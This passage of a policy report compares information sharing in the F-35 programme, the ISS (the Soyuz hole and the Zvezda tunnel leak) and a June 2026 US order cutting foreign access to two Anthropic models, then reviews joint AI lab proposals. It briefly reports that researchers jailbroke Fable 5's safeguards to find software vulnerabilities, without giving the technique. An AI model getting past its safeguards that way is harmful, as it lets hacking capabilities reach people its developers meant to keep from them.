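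Most of the British interviewees accepted that the United States had to protect sensitive technology, but they objected to rules that covered almost everything, down to nuts and bolts. Several wanted stricter protection for far fewer items, and one official argued that officials who treated everything as vital would fail to protect the truly sensitive items. Their objection to overusing the markings is consistent with the defenders' argument.

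Originator control works less well when the partners' contributions cannot be separated. A document can keep its author's label when it passes between partners, and the captain in the NATO office could cut out the paragraphs she was not allowed to share. In a jointly built product, the strongest partner's rules tend to spread to the rest. British interviewees called this contamination, because once British software was mixed with American software, Britain would need American permission to sell it elsewhere. Britain had less control over American sales. An official complained that the United States had been promoting the F-35 to Israel without first discussing a sale with Britain, although the aircraft contained British parts and Britain had its own rules on transfers.

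Model weights would be an extreme case of this. If A, B and C all supplied data and code for one training run, nobody could later separate B's contribution to the weights from the others'. The partners would have to decide in advance whose consent was needed, because a rule that gave control to the originator would not specify who the originator was.

It would at least be clear which country produced a safety finding, but requiring that country's consent before sharing it further could do more harm. If a team from A found a dangerous fault and released the result only to B, B's government could read the warning but would still need A's permission to pass it to C.

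## The International Space Station: safety findings kept by one partner

American and Russian crews have lived together on the International Space Station (ISS) since 2000, but each country has kept the detailed designs of its own half private. The American and Russian space agencies, NASA and Roscosmos, run the station with those of Canada, Europe and Japan. Unlike the F-35's partners, the two main owners are rivals, and a crack in either half can leak the air that everyone aboard breathes.

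### Two halves that need each other

SpacePolicyOnline.com's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter Due to Russian Segment Air Leak* (2026) explains that the station has two interdependent segments. The American segment includes European and Japanese modules and a Canadian robotic arm. The Russian segment keeps the station at the right altitude and orientation, and draws part of its electricity from American solar panels. Running the station takes at least one person each from NASA and the Russian space agency, so every Russian crew includes an American and every NASA crew includes a Russian.

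Neither agency needs to know how the other's equipment works inside, as long as it knows what happens where the two halves connect. Engineers record this in interface control documents. For a power cable, the document would give the voltage, the maximum current, the connector's shape and what happens after a short circuit. A Russian engineer could design a fan from this document without seeing the drawings of the American power converter.

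The 1998 Intergovernmental Agreement between the partner governments takes a similar approach. Under Article 19, partners normally pass on, without restriction, the data needed for interfaces, integration and safety. If a safety question calls for detailed design or manufacturing data, the owner may mark the data to limit their use. No partner has to transfer data if its own laws forbid the transfer.

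For American staff, those laws include the export controls that also governed the F-35, so a NASA engineer needs permission to show a Russian colleague in Houston how to make a controlled valve. An existing approval may let the engineer tell him how much pressure the valve can hold but not how to make its seal. Staff therefore have to know before a meeting which answers they can give.

NASA sets the overall safety requirements for the station and leads the reviews of it as a whole, while each agency has to show that its own equipment complies. Much of this work goes through hazard reports, which each describe something that could go wrong, its possible causes, the safeguards against each cause and how engineers checked them. A report on a battery fire might list overheating as a cause, an automatic cut-off as the safeguard and a ground test as the check. Reviewers from another agency can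 ask about a cause the report leaves out, but they usually depend on the builder for the test results.

Boeing has certified the structure of the American segment through 2028, and the other partners certify their own segments, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024). NASA officials told the auditors that they trusted Roscosmos's process and its ability to certify the Russian segment to 2030.

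| What a NASA engineer wants to know about the Russian segment | What NASA gets |
|---|---|
| Loads and voltages where the segments meet | The figures, in an interface document |
| Known hazards and their safeguards | Hazard reports and a chance to question them |
| Whether a module is sound | Roscosmos's certification |
| How a factory made a part | Little, unless a safety question requires it |
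| Whether the station is losing air | Its own measurements |

### The hole in the Soyuz

On 29 August 2018 NASA reported a slow fall in cabin pressure. The crew of three Americans, two Russians and a German traced it to a hole in a Soyuz, a Russian crew capsule that had arrived nearly three months earlier (Live Science's *Russia Says It Will Keep Source of Hole (and Air Leak) on Soyuz Secret*, 2019). They plugged the hole with sealant and tape.

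Space debris was the first suspected cause of the hole. Dmitry Rogozin, the head of Roscosmos, soon said that someone had drilled it with a "wavering hand" after several attempts, and that he could not rule out sabotage. Fortune (2018) reported that the Russians were running the investigation because they had built the capsule, and that they promised to name any culprit they found. A former employee of Energia, the capsule's manufacturer, told Russian media that technicians there had made similar mistakes before.

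In a joint statement with Roscosmos, NASA said Rogozin had told its administrator, Jim Bridenstine, about a Roscosmos-led commission to find the cause of the hole. The two men agreed not to speculate until the commission finished, according to *Bridenstine, Rogozin Discuss Soyuz MS-09 Hole, Will Meet in Person Next Month* (2018). NASA later described both agencies as investigating, but the factory, its records and its workers were all in Russia.

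Without the commission, the crew could establish a good deal, but not what had happened in the factory. They had found the hole, photographed it and seen that the patch held. They could also vouch for one another. Andrew Feustel, the American commander, told ABC News that the crew "had nothing to do with this" (Fortune, 2018). He was not a neutral witness, but he had shared the station with his Russian crewmates all summer.

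Before anyone knew what had caused the hole, NASA had to decide whether the American astronaut Nick Hague should fly to the station in another Soyuz on 11 October. In a statement before the launch, NASA noted that Rogozin had reportedly excluded a manufacturing defect. It reasoned that this pointed to an isolated problem that did not "categorically affect future production", and added that the hole was not necessarily deliberate. NASA's reassurance about other capsules therefore rested on a Russian finding, reported in the Russian press, that it could not check. If a worker had drilled the hole by accident and covered it up, other capsules might have had hidden repairs.

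NASA also had no other way to send people to the station, because it had retired the Space Shuttle in 2011 and no American spacecraft carried astronauts there again until 2020. Hague flew, and his rocket failed within minutes for an unrelated reason. He and his Russian crewmate landed safely.

In December, cosmonauts inspected the hole from outside during a spacewalk. Later that month the Soyuz took its crew home, and the compartment with the hole burned up on the way down, as it does on every flight. Roscosmos had the samples. IFLScience reported that one of the cosmonauts, Sergei Prokopyev, said the hole had been drilled from the inside, but this did not settle who had drilled it or where.

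Two days before Hague's launch, Bridenstine was sure that investigators would find the cause (Heintz (2018)). In September 2019 Rogozin told a youth science conference that they had found it. "What happened is clear to us, but we won't tell you anything," he said, adding, "We may have some secrets" (Space Daily's *Roscosmos finds causes of hole in Soyuz MS-09, but won't disclose them* (2019)). He might have been playing to his audience, but Bridenstine confirmed the next day that Roscosmos had not shared the cause with NASA, saying, "They have not told me anything" (AIAA's *Bridenstine Vows To Find Answers About Russian ISS Mishap* (2019)). He called holes in the station unacceptable, promised to speak to Rogozin and said he did not want one item to set the relationship back. Neither agency appears to have published the findings since.

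### The leak in the Russian tunnel

The second incident has lasted much longer. Zvezda, one of the main Russian modules, has a short tunnel at one end, called the PrK, that leads to a port for Progress cargo ships. The partners noticed in September 2019 that it was losing air. A year later cosmonauts found a crack about four centimetres long and sealed it, which slowed the leak but did not stop it. They have been finding and patching cracks there ever since, and keep the tunnel shut when they are not unloading a ship.

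In 2021 the NASA Office of Inspector General recommended that NASA identify and reduce the risks from the cracks before agreeing to extend the station's life. NASA accepted only part of the recommendation. Kathy Lueders, NASA's head of space operations, replied that at worst the partners could seal off the tunnel and lose the port, and that NASA was confident about extending the station's life while it studied the cracks (SpaceNews). In 2022 the Biden administration extended the station's life through 2030.

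The leak then doubled to about a kilogram of air a day in February 2024 and reached 1.7 kilograms a day in April, according to Portfolio's *Megálljt parancsolt az Egyesült Államok Oroszországnak* (2026), a Hungarian report drawing on NASA's figures. NASA raised its risk rating to the maximum, five out of five for both likelihood and impact. Yet officials in the same programme told the inspector general that the leak did not immediately endanger the station's structure.

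In this case Roscosmos did share evidence. The inspector general found that the two agencies were exchanging metal samples, welds and Roscosmos's investigation reports, and had narrowed the search for the cause to the tunnel's welds. They still disagreed about the cause. Russian engineers thought the most likely one was fatigue from tiny, repeated vibrations. NASA suspected several causes acting together, including air pressure, stresses left over in the metal, the material's properties and the conditions in space.

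Reducing vibration might stop new cracks from forming if vibration alone is to blame, but it may not help much if old metal is giving way under several stresses. Bob Cabana, a former astronaut who chairs NASA's advisory committee on the station, described the disagreement between the agencies in November 2024, after his committee had met its Russian counterpart in Moscow. He said Roscosmos did not think it realistic that the tunnel would break apart, while NASA feared a "catastrophic failure", according to *The ISS has been leaking for 5 years* (2024).

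The agencies also had not agreed on what leak rate was too high. Roscosmos was confident that it would notice such a leak in time to close the hatch. Closing it permanently would leave the station without a cargo port that Russia's ships used and require extra propellant, so Roscosmos may have had more reason than NASA to wait.

In June 2025 NASA postponed a private mission, Axiom-4, apparently to check that the latest repairs had worked. The leak then stabilised, and on 25 March 2026 a senior NASA official, Joel Montalbano, told a congressional committee that there were no more leaks. A month later Cabana was more cautious, saying that the two sides had made progress on the cause but still disagreed about the severity and the consequences. They had agreed to run further tests and to continue a precaution that NASA had introduced. Whenever cosmonauts open the tunnel, the crew closes a hatch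 between the Russian and American segments, and people stay on their own sides.

The mixed crew splits up while the tunnel is open. This protects the people on the American side but also takes them away from where they might see the work, so NASA has to follow it through instruments and radio.

### The saw and the lifeboat

According to The Insider's Russian news report *«Роскосмос» законсервирует переходную камеру на модуле «Звезда»* (2026), the leak returned in May 2026. In the first days of June Roscosmos found that it had grown to about two pounds (0.9 kilograms) a day. Ars Technica's *Russia appears set to address long-term, serious space station cracks* (2026) describes the dispute that followed, based on NASA officials' accounts. On Thursday 4 June Roscosmos told NASA that it planned to work on the new cracks with a drill. It had not shown NASA an analysis of the problem or explained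 why the repair would work. NASA threatened to put its astronauts in their spacecraft as a public sign of disagreement, but "they didn't care," one NASA official said.

On Friday morning the Russians seemed to back down, but then cosmonauts approached the tunnel with a saw to remove a bracket that carried some of the load. Roscosmos was not responding to NASA, according to the same officials. At 9:03 Eastern time, NASA's mission control ordered five of the seven people aboard into a docked American capsule, Crew Dragon, ready to leave. One of the five was a Russian, Andrey Fedyaev, who had arrived in that capsule. The two cosmonauts doing the repair stayed behind, with their own Soyuz at the far end of the station.

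About two hours later, Roscosmos postponed the cutting and took more measurements instead. The cosmonauts had found two possible leak sites and sealed one. In public, both agencies were calmer. A NASA spokesperson told AFP that the Russians had wanted to be "extra safe, extra precautionary" (ETV Bharat's *Air Leak Concerns On Space Station Briefly Prompt Astronauts To Take Shelter* (2026)), and Roscosmos said that the leak was no threat (Axios' *Why the International Space Station keeps leaking* (2026)). The Ars Technica account comes from one side of an argument, but NASA's statement that cutting the bracket could have increased the risk to the structure supports the account's main point.

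NASA could measure the leak and knew what tools the cosmonauts meant to use, but it had no analysis of how the tunnel would behave without the bracket. Roscosmos was responsible for the module and best placed to provide that analysis, but may not have done one. NASA had to decide whether to evacuate most of the crew without knowing whether Roscosmos had good reasons for its plan, or any reasons at all.

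By late October the argument had moved to whether to give up the tunnel. Anatoly Zak, who runs the website RussianSpaceWeb, wrote that Roscosmos would close it permanently. Georgy Trishkin, a Russian analyst citing unnamed sources, said that NASA had pressed for this. On 29 October the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, said, "We are not mothballing anything," according to Kommersant's *Глава «Роскосмоса» опроверг сообщения о консервации модуля «Звезда» на МКС* (2026). His deputy, Sergei Krikalev, had said that the tunnel was being kept at 200–250 millimetres of mercury, roughly a quarter to a third of normal air pressure, and could still be used for refuelling and for adjusting the station's orbit.

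The next cargo ship reached the station in late November, when Zvezda's port was next in turn. It docked instead at Rassvet, a module that normally takes crewed capsules, according to Kommersant's *Грузовой корабль «Прогресс МС-36» с «Теледроидом» пристыковался к МКС* (2026). Roscosmos's announcements did not name the port, so the newspaper worked it out from the live broadcast and a NASA report. Zak, in *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda*, had expected the ship to dock twice because of the closure. The docking at Rassvet fits Zak's account better than Bakanov's, though it does not show that the closure is permanent.

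### Does the station's long life show that secrecy is harmless?

The partnership has lasted longer than most people predicted. By 2024 the station had received 279 people from 22 countries. The partnership continued after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which led CERN to end its agreements with Russia. A defender of closed designs can fairly say that rivals have run a dangerous machine for more than 25 years without sharing their design drawings with each other, and that no one has died aboard.

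But the partners had strong reasons to stay together even if the secrecy was hurting them, because neither can easily run the station alone. NASA needs Russian engines even to bring the station down safely at the end of its life, and in 2024 NASA's inspector general warned that without a Russian commitment it was unclear whether a controlled descent was possible. The partnership's long survival is therefore weak evidence of how much the secrecy harmed it.

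Shared danger explains more of the record. By the time Rogozin refused to explain the hole, the crew had long since patched it and the compartment no longer existed, so his silence put no cosmonaut at immediate risk. The tunnel was a continuing threat to people from both countries, and in that case Roscosmos handed over samples and reports. But the two cases also differ in who might be blamed. An honest account of the hole might have embarrassed a Russian factory or implicated a crew member, whereas cracks in an old module need not be anyone's fault.

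The events of June 2026 are harder to fit. The danger was at its most obvious, and Roscosmos, if the NASA officials are right, prepared to cut into the structure without showing its partner an analysis. Two cosmonauts would have been closest to any failure, so Russia did not lack a stake in the outcome. It apparently judged the risk differently. Shared danger makes partners careful only about the dangers they believe in. (A joint AI project could count on it even less, since a flaw in a model may harm outsiders and spare the staff who keep quiet about it.)

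NASA was also in a stronger position in June than in 2018, because it had its own spacecraft at the station. It could protect its people and make its disagreement public without waiting for Roscosmos to explain itself. It is unclear whether this changed the Russians' minds, but they postponed the work soon afterwards.

More disclosure would probably not have ended the dispute over the tunnel, because the two agencies had studied the same metal for years and still disagreed. They could have agreed to close the hatch for good at a set leak rate. Both can measure the loss of air, so neither would have had to trust the other's analysis to show that the leak had reached that rate.

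## The June 2026 order that cut foreign staff off from two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to get a licence before any foreign person used its two newest models. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone without US citizenship or a green card. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company complied by switching the models off for every customer. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

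This is the only one of the seven cases that concerns AI, but it is the least like a joint project. One government gave an order to one company in a dispute about whether a model's safeguards worked. No partner state had put money or staff into the models or had a right to monitor them. The case still shows how a nationality rule works when officials apply it to an AI company at short notice.

### Two models and a warning

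In April 2026 Anthropic showed an early version of Mythos to a small group of industry partners, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). It had warned about the model's hacking abilities and held it back from wide release. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners only. Both are the same underlying model, according to National Law Review. Fable 5 has safeguards against misuse, including hacking, and Mythos 5 has some of them lifted.

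Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the government. Accounts of what the researchers achieved differ. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says they found software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

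### From the order to its withdrawal

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required an "individually-validated license" before Anthropic exported or transferred either model to any destination or to any foreign person anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model. That night Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its older ones running.

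Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

Accounts of what happened before the letter come largely from unnamed sources, who disagree. In *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official told Axios that the government had tried unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps for a few weeks. On Anthropic's side, a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved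 it before its release, and Fortune's source said that officials had not previously mentioned any national security threat. Both accounts could be partly right if officials approved the release and changed their minds after hearing from Amazon.

On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington the next day, and talks continued almost daily for two weeks.

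Lutnick first eased the order on Friday 26 June in a second letter, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) was first to report. He wrote that suitable safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" and removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor counted more than 100 American companies and agencies on the list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

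On Tuesday 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

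The two June letters sorted people as follows for Mythos 5, the restricted model:

| Person | Licence needed 12–26 June | Licence needed 26–30 June |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen at Anthropic's offices | No | No |
| Indian citizen at Anthropic, with a green card | No | No |
| Indian citizen at Anthropic, on a work visa | Yes | No |
| Canadian citizen at a listed US company, on a work visa | Yes | No |
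| Canadian citizen at an unlisted US company, on a work visa | Yes | Yes |
| French citizen at a firm in Lyon | Yes | Yes |

For two weeks the rule depended mainly on immigration status. After 26 June it also depended on the employer, as CERN's rule for Russian institutes did. Under the second letter, the Indian researcher on a work visa at Anthropic could now use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for Fable 5, which had been open to the public. Officials were probably thinking of Fable 5's many outside users and did not consider staff separately.

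### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

The June order skipped the usual first step under the deemed-export rule, in which a company works out whether a technology is on the government's control list and which countries' citizens need a licence to see it. If an American chip firm employs a Dutch engineer and a Chinese engineer, for example, an exception for partner countries might let the Dutch engineer see a controlled design without a licence. Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens, so the firm would have to apply for a licence for the Chinese engineer.

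Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will reach someone who isn't authorised to have it. They may attach conditions to an approval. The firm must keep the engineer away from the controlled work until it has the licence.

Firms manage this with a technology control plan, written procedures that set out who may see controlled technology and on what terms. The Commerce Department's export office, BIS, looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Under its plan, the chip firm might keep the design in a locked folder that most staff would never need, block the Chinese engineer's badge from one laboratory and check every year that both measures work.

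In June, Lutnick named two models instead of a type of technology, and he required a licence for people of every foreign nationality. He used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular transfers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes his two legal grounds. The first was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. The second was a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought officials had a factual basis for worrying about those services, but they knew of no precedent for using the regulation against every foreign person.

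The letter also treated using a model as exporting it. When someone asks Fable 5 a question, text goes to a server and text comes back, but the weights don't move. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, draws the same distinction between access to a capability and possession of the technology. An AI company that relied on the older view had little reason under export law to ask customers for their citizenship.

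Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a Brazilian student in Boston. If an American bank had built Fable 5 into its software, Anthropic would have seen requests from the bank's account but not the Canadian analyst who typed them. National Law Review lists other indirect routes to the model, including automated agents and tools that pass code to it. To block only the people the order covered, Anthropic would have had to check the status of its own users and make every business customer check theirs.

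It could not do that on a Friday evening. Reddie suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but he offers no evidence that Anthropic intended one.

Anthropic could split access by nationality among its own employees, because an employer normally knows which of its staff need a visa to work. For customers, the order worked as a recall.

### The effect on foreign staff

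Little is known about how the split affected the company internally. NDTV, citing The New York Times, reported that employees were confused and worried, and that many still did not understand the reason for the order nearly a week later. Anthropic did not say in its statement how many employees the order affected, or whether its American staff kept using the models.

Despite its headline, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reports that the order did not apply to Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher at Anthropic, because he holds a green card. False rumours had spread that he could not use his employer's models because of his passport.

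The order may have slowed the fix the government wanted, because it barred foreign engineers without a licence from running Fable 5 to check whether the new filter blocked the jailbreak. The easing of 26 June did not change that. Anthropic has not said publicly whether the restriction delayed the fix.

Foreign safety testers faced the same barrier. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the UK government's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards. The letter covered every destination abroad, so the institute would have needed a licence to repeat its tests after 12 June. It had worked with Anthropic by arrangement and was not a partner in building the model. A partner state in a joint project might have a treaty right to test, and could at least protest if an order like this one violated that right.

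Just Security, citing The Information, reports that the letter revived fears across the AI industry of a crackdown on foreign staff. According to the same report, administration officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that President Trump issued on 2 June. Just Security does not name the officials, and the published order does not show how seriously they considered the idea.

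OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, limited the 26 June release of its GPT-5.6 model to a short list of partners at the government's request. The reported limits applied to customers, not to OpenAI's foreign employees.

### How many researchers a nationality rule would reach

A rule against foreign staff could affect a large part of the American AI workforce, though no published figure gives the exact share. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated.

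That number overstates how many people the June order would cover if the government applied it everywhere. It includes green-card holders, people who have since become US citizens and presumably some Americans who studied abroad. Chow wrote that the order extended to Anthropic's "foreign-born employees", but a researcher born in Seoul who has become a US citizen would not have needed a licence.

MacroPolo, a think tank that tracks where AI researchers come from, measured education instead. Among researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38 per cent earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. According to Just Security, MacroPolo also found that 72 per cent of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. Degrees do not show citizenship either, but these researchers matter here because Chinese citizens have the most difficulty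 getting licences.

No company publishes a breakdown of its staff by nationality. The members of a joint project would have to collect one before agreeing to split access by nationality, to know how many of their engineers the split would exclude.

### The case for the order, and the objections

Anthropic had said that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards. If officials believed someone had found a way around those safeguards, every hour the model stayed online gave hostile intelligence services a chance to use it against American networks. The executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary testing, so the administration had no ordinary power to recall a model, and the administration said Anthropic had already refused to pause. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, defended the speed of the settlement, saying the government had worked for just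 two weeks to protect security while keeping America's lead.

There is also an argument for including employees, although Lutnick does not seem to have made it. Staff often use internal models that are more capable and less restricted than the public versions. Just Security points out that testing whether a model can help make a weapon may show the tester how to make one.

The argument is weaker for the order Lutnick actually gave. The jailbreak was a way for outsiders to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and an employee who already had access to the less restricted Mythos 5 did not need a jailbreak to misuse it. A rule based on nationality also did nothing about American employees or an American criminal who might have used the same technique.

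Anthropic's main objection was that other models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic's tests found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own older Claude Opus 4.8 could reproduce the results. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model. The company had a great deal to lose, having filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, so its tests were not neutral evidence. The open letter from outside security experts gives its claim some independent support, though they also wanted to keep using the model.

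Critics also objected to the procedure. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent, fair process set by law and based on technical facts. Mayer Brown reports that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to cancel the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal authority. The government's motives were harder to judge because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national security blacklist.

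The order also harmed allies that had no part in the dispute. Axios reported that losing the models had weakened their cyber defences, and Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated by their dependence on decisions in Washington. The easing of 26 June did not help most allies, because the listed organisations were American.

### Vetting people in proportion to their access

In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel propose keeping foreign staff and checking each person more closely the more damage they could do. For most employees, the company would check immigration status and government lists. People who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous abilities, would also have their foreign contacts reviewed, using a test modelled on the substantive-contacts test in the US arms rules. The few who could move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the strictest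 checks, adapted from the government's guidelines for security clearances, which consider foreign influence and financial weakness. The company would keep checking them after they started work.

Suppose an AI company employs two Chinese citizens. One designs the menus in its app, and the other can copy the model weights. Under the June order, neither could have used the new models without a licence. Under graduated vetting, the designer would pass a quick check, while investigators would closely examine the engineer's travel, family and finances. An American engineer in that job would face the same scrutiny if the company applied the clearance guidelines to everyone.

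Khawam and Schnabel's proposal includes a technology control plan adapted to AI. A chip firm can record who opened a file, but an AI model can write controlled information that was never in any file. Companies would therefore record what staff ask internal models and what the models answer.

Employment law makes the deeper checks harder. In California, where most of the leading companies are based, an employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the person being checked what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and offer them a copy of the report. A specialist in economic espionage told a Senate committee that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, since they should not hand such an assessment to the person it concerns. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government do the sensitive part of the vetting and send the company only a recommendation.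 A presidential memorandum issued about a week before the Anthropic letter listed help with vetting among the services agencies could offer AI companies.

That solution would be harder to accept in a joint project. If A's government investigated B's engineers and shared only its verdict, B could not tell whether A had rejected someone because they were a security risk or because they were an inconvenient witness. The partners would need a shared vetting office, or a way for B to see A's reasons.

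Nationality would still matter under the proposal, because ordinary export law would still require a licence before some foreign staff could see certain controlled technology. The arms rules are stricter, because the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. A company cannot always know in advance whether a model will produce information that those rules cover, so Khawam and Schnabel expect companies to keep Chinese staff out of some tests designed to draw out weapons knowledge. Graduated vetting would therefore open most of the work to Chinese staff but keep them from some of the most important safety findings.

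### What followed by December 2026

The government did not turn the June order into a general rule on foreign staff, but it kept influencing who could use the newest models. In July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was deciding which companies could use them. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, adds that the government had to approve Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of partners. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approved releases, according to a copy of its report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). These reports concern which organisations get access, and none describes a limit on employees by nationality.

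BIS later issued a general rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips and servers, which took effect on 19 November. The announcement (BIS, 2026) did not mention the staff of AI companies or the use of models. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule requires licences for chips going to data centres that sell large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. That test depends on where the customer company is based, so it does not cover a Chinese researcher at a company in San Francisco.

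The same rule formally removed a control on exporting model weights that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce. As of early December, no publicly known rule governed whether foreign employees could use their own company's frontier models. For guidance, the companies had only the June precedent and the two letters in which Lutnick had reserved the right to change his mind.

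## Proposals for joint AI projects and what each lets partners see

Governments that built advanced AI together could agree on access rules beforehand, rather than impose them overnight as in June 2026. Yet of five designs researchers have proposed for such a project, four contain no rule on which nationalities may see what, and the published summary of the fifth mentions none. The designers paid more attention to voting rights, building security and who holds the keys.

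### One closed laboratory

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most valuable work better than people.) Member states would forbid anyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computing, and keep advanced chips from states that refused to join.

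Security would resemble that of a weapons laboratory. Scientists would work in compartments, pass strict background checks and accept monitoring of their private lives. The computers would not be connected to the internet. Anyone who revealed classified information could go to prison, and scientists who left could not join a similar project elsewhere. The site would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. *Taking control* (2023), another proposal for MAGIC, also calls for security clearances and for recruiting researchers from around the world.

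Hausenloy and colleagues would choose scientists by expertise, conflicts of interest and security checks, with as much international representation as possible. A Kenyan engineer could therefore be chosen, but Kenya would have no guaranteed place. They concede that wide membership conflicts with security, and would accept "broad participation in the moratorium, but narrow participation in the most advanced research". They argue that states would join even without access to the research, because they would still gain economically and be safer.

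The laboratory would also vet its results before sharing them with other researchers, including those in member states. For example, a way to get the same ability from a smaller model that is easier to control would help safety, but others could use it to make the largest existing models far more capable. The vetting would apply to all outside researchers, whatever their citizenship, so it would not split access by nationality.

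Member states would check one another for forbidden training runs, mainly through cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' computing jobs. These checks would cover only work outside the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues do not explain how a member would check on the laboratory itself, who would assign people to compartments, or whether a scientist who saw something alarming could tell her own government without risking prison. Those gaps matter because a state that obeyed the ban would have given up building its own frontier models.

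The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, has also designed a joint laboratory. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) bases the laboratory's procedures and decision-making on biosafety level 4 laboratories, where researchers handle the most dangerous pathogens. The paper covers how to protect research secrets, prevent leaks, and respond if the laboratory's work uncovers a threat to global security. A summary on the news site PYMNTS gives no rule for staff of different nationalities.

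### An American project with allied partners

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a joint AI project modelled on the F-35 programme. The United States and democratic allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands would pay for the computing, and private companies would help to build and run it. He estimated that training a model with 10,000 times the computing of GPT-4, which he thought possible by 2030, would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

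The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would run their physical, computer and personnel security. Belfield thinks giving every state a vote would risk deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. He expects the American government to decide after notifying or consulting the others. An unhappy ally could complain, or leave and withdraw its money.

The allies would still learn some useful things. Belfield thinks a joint project would have to tell its members when a training run would start, how long it would last, and how much computing power and which data it would use. He counts this as a safety advantage because a national project could hide a run more easily. An engineer from an allied country could compare the announced plan with what the machines were doing if she had access to the building.

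It is unclear whether she could. Belfield notes that many government facilities require employees to be citizens, or even native-born, and to have no close friends or family in hostile states. American employers may not discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it. He cites these rules to show how much AI companies would have to change to keep out a hostile state's spies, and does not address whether the partnership would apply them to allied staff. If it did, British and Japanese engineers could not work at a site their taxes had helped pay for.

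Belfield suggests two ways for partner countries to use the finished model. They could send it questions through an interface while the weights stayed in the United States. Alternatively, the project could transfer the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which could adapt the model to local needs. He compares this to sending reactor fuel from a central enrichment plant to power stations. Inspectors would watch the licence holders to stop them copying the weights or training dangerous abilities into the model. Specialists in a country that held the weights could examine the model much more closely than people who could only question it, though they still would not see how the Americans had trained it.

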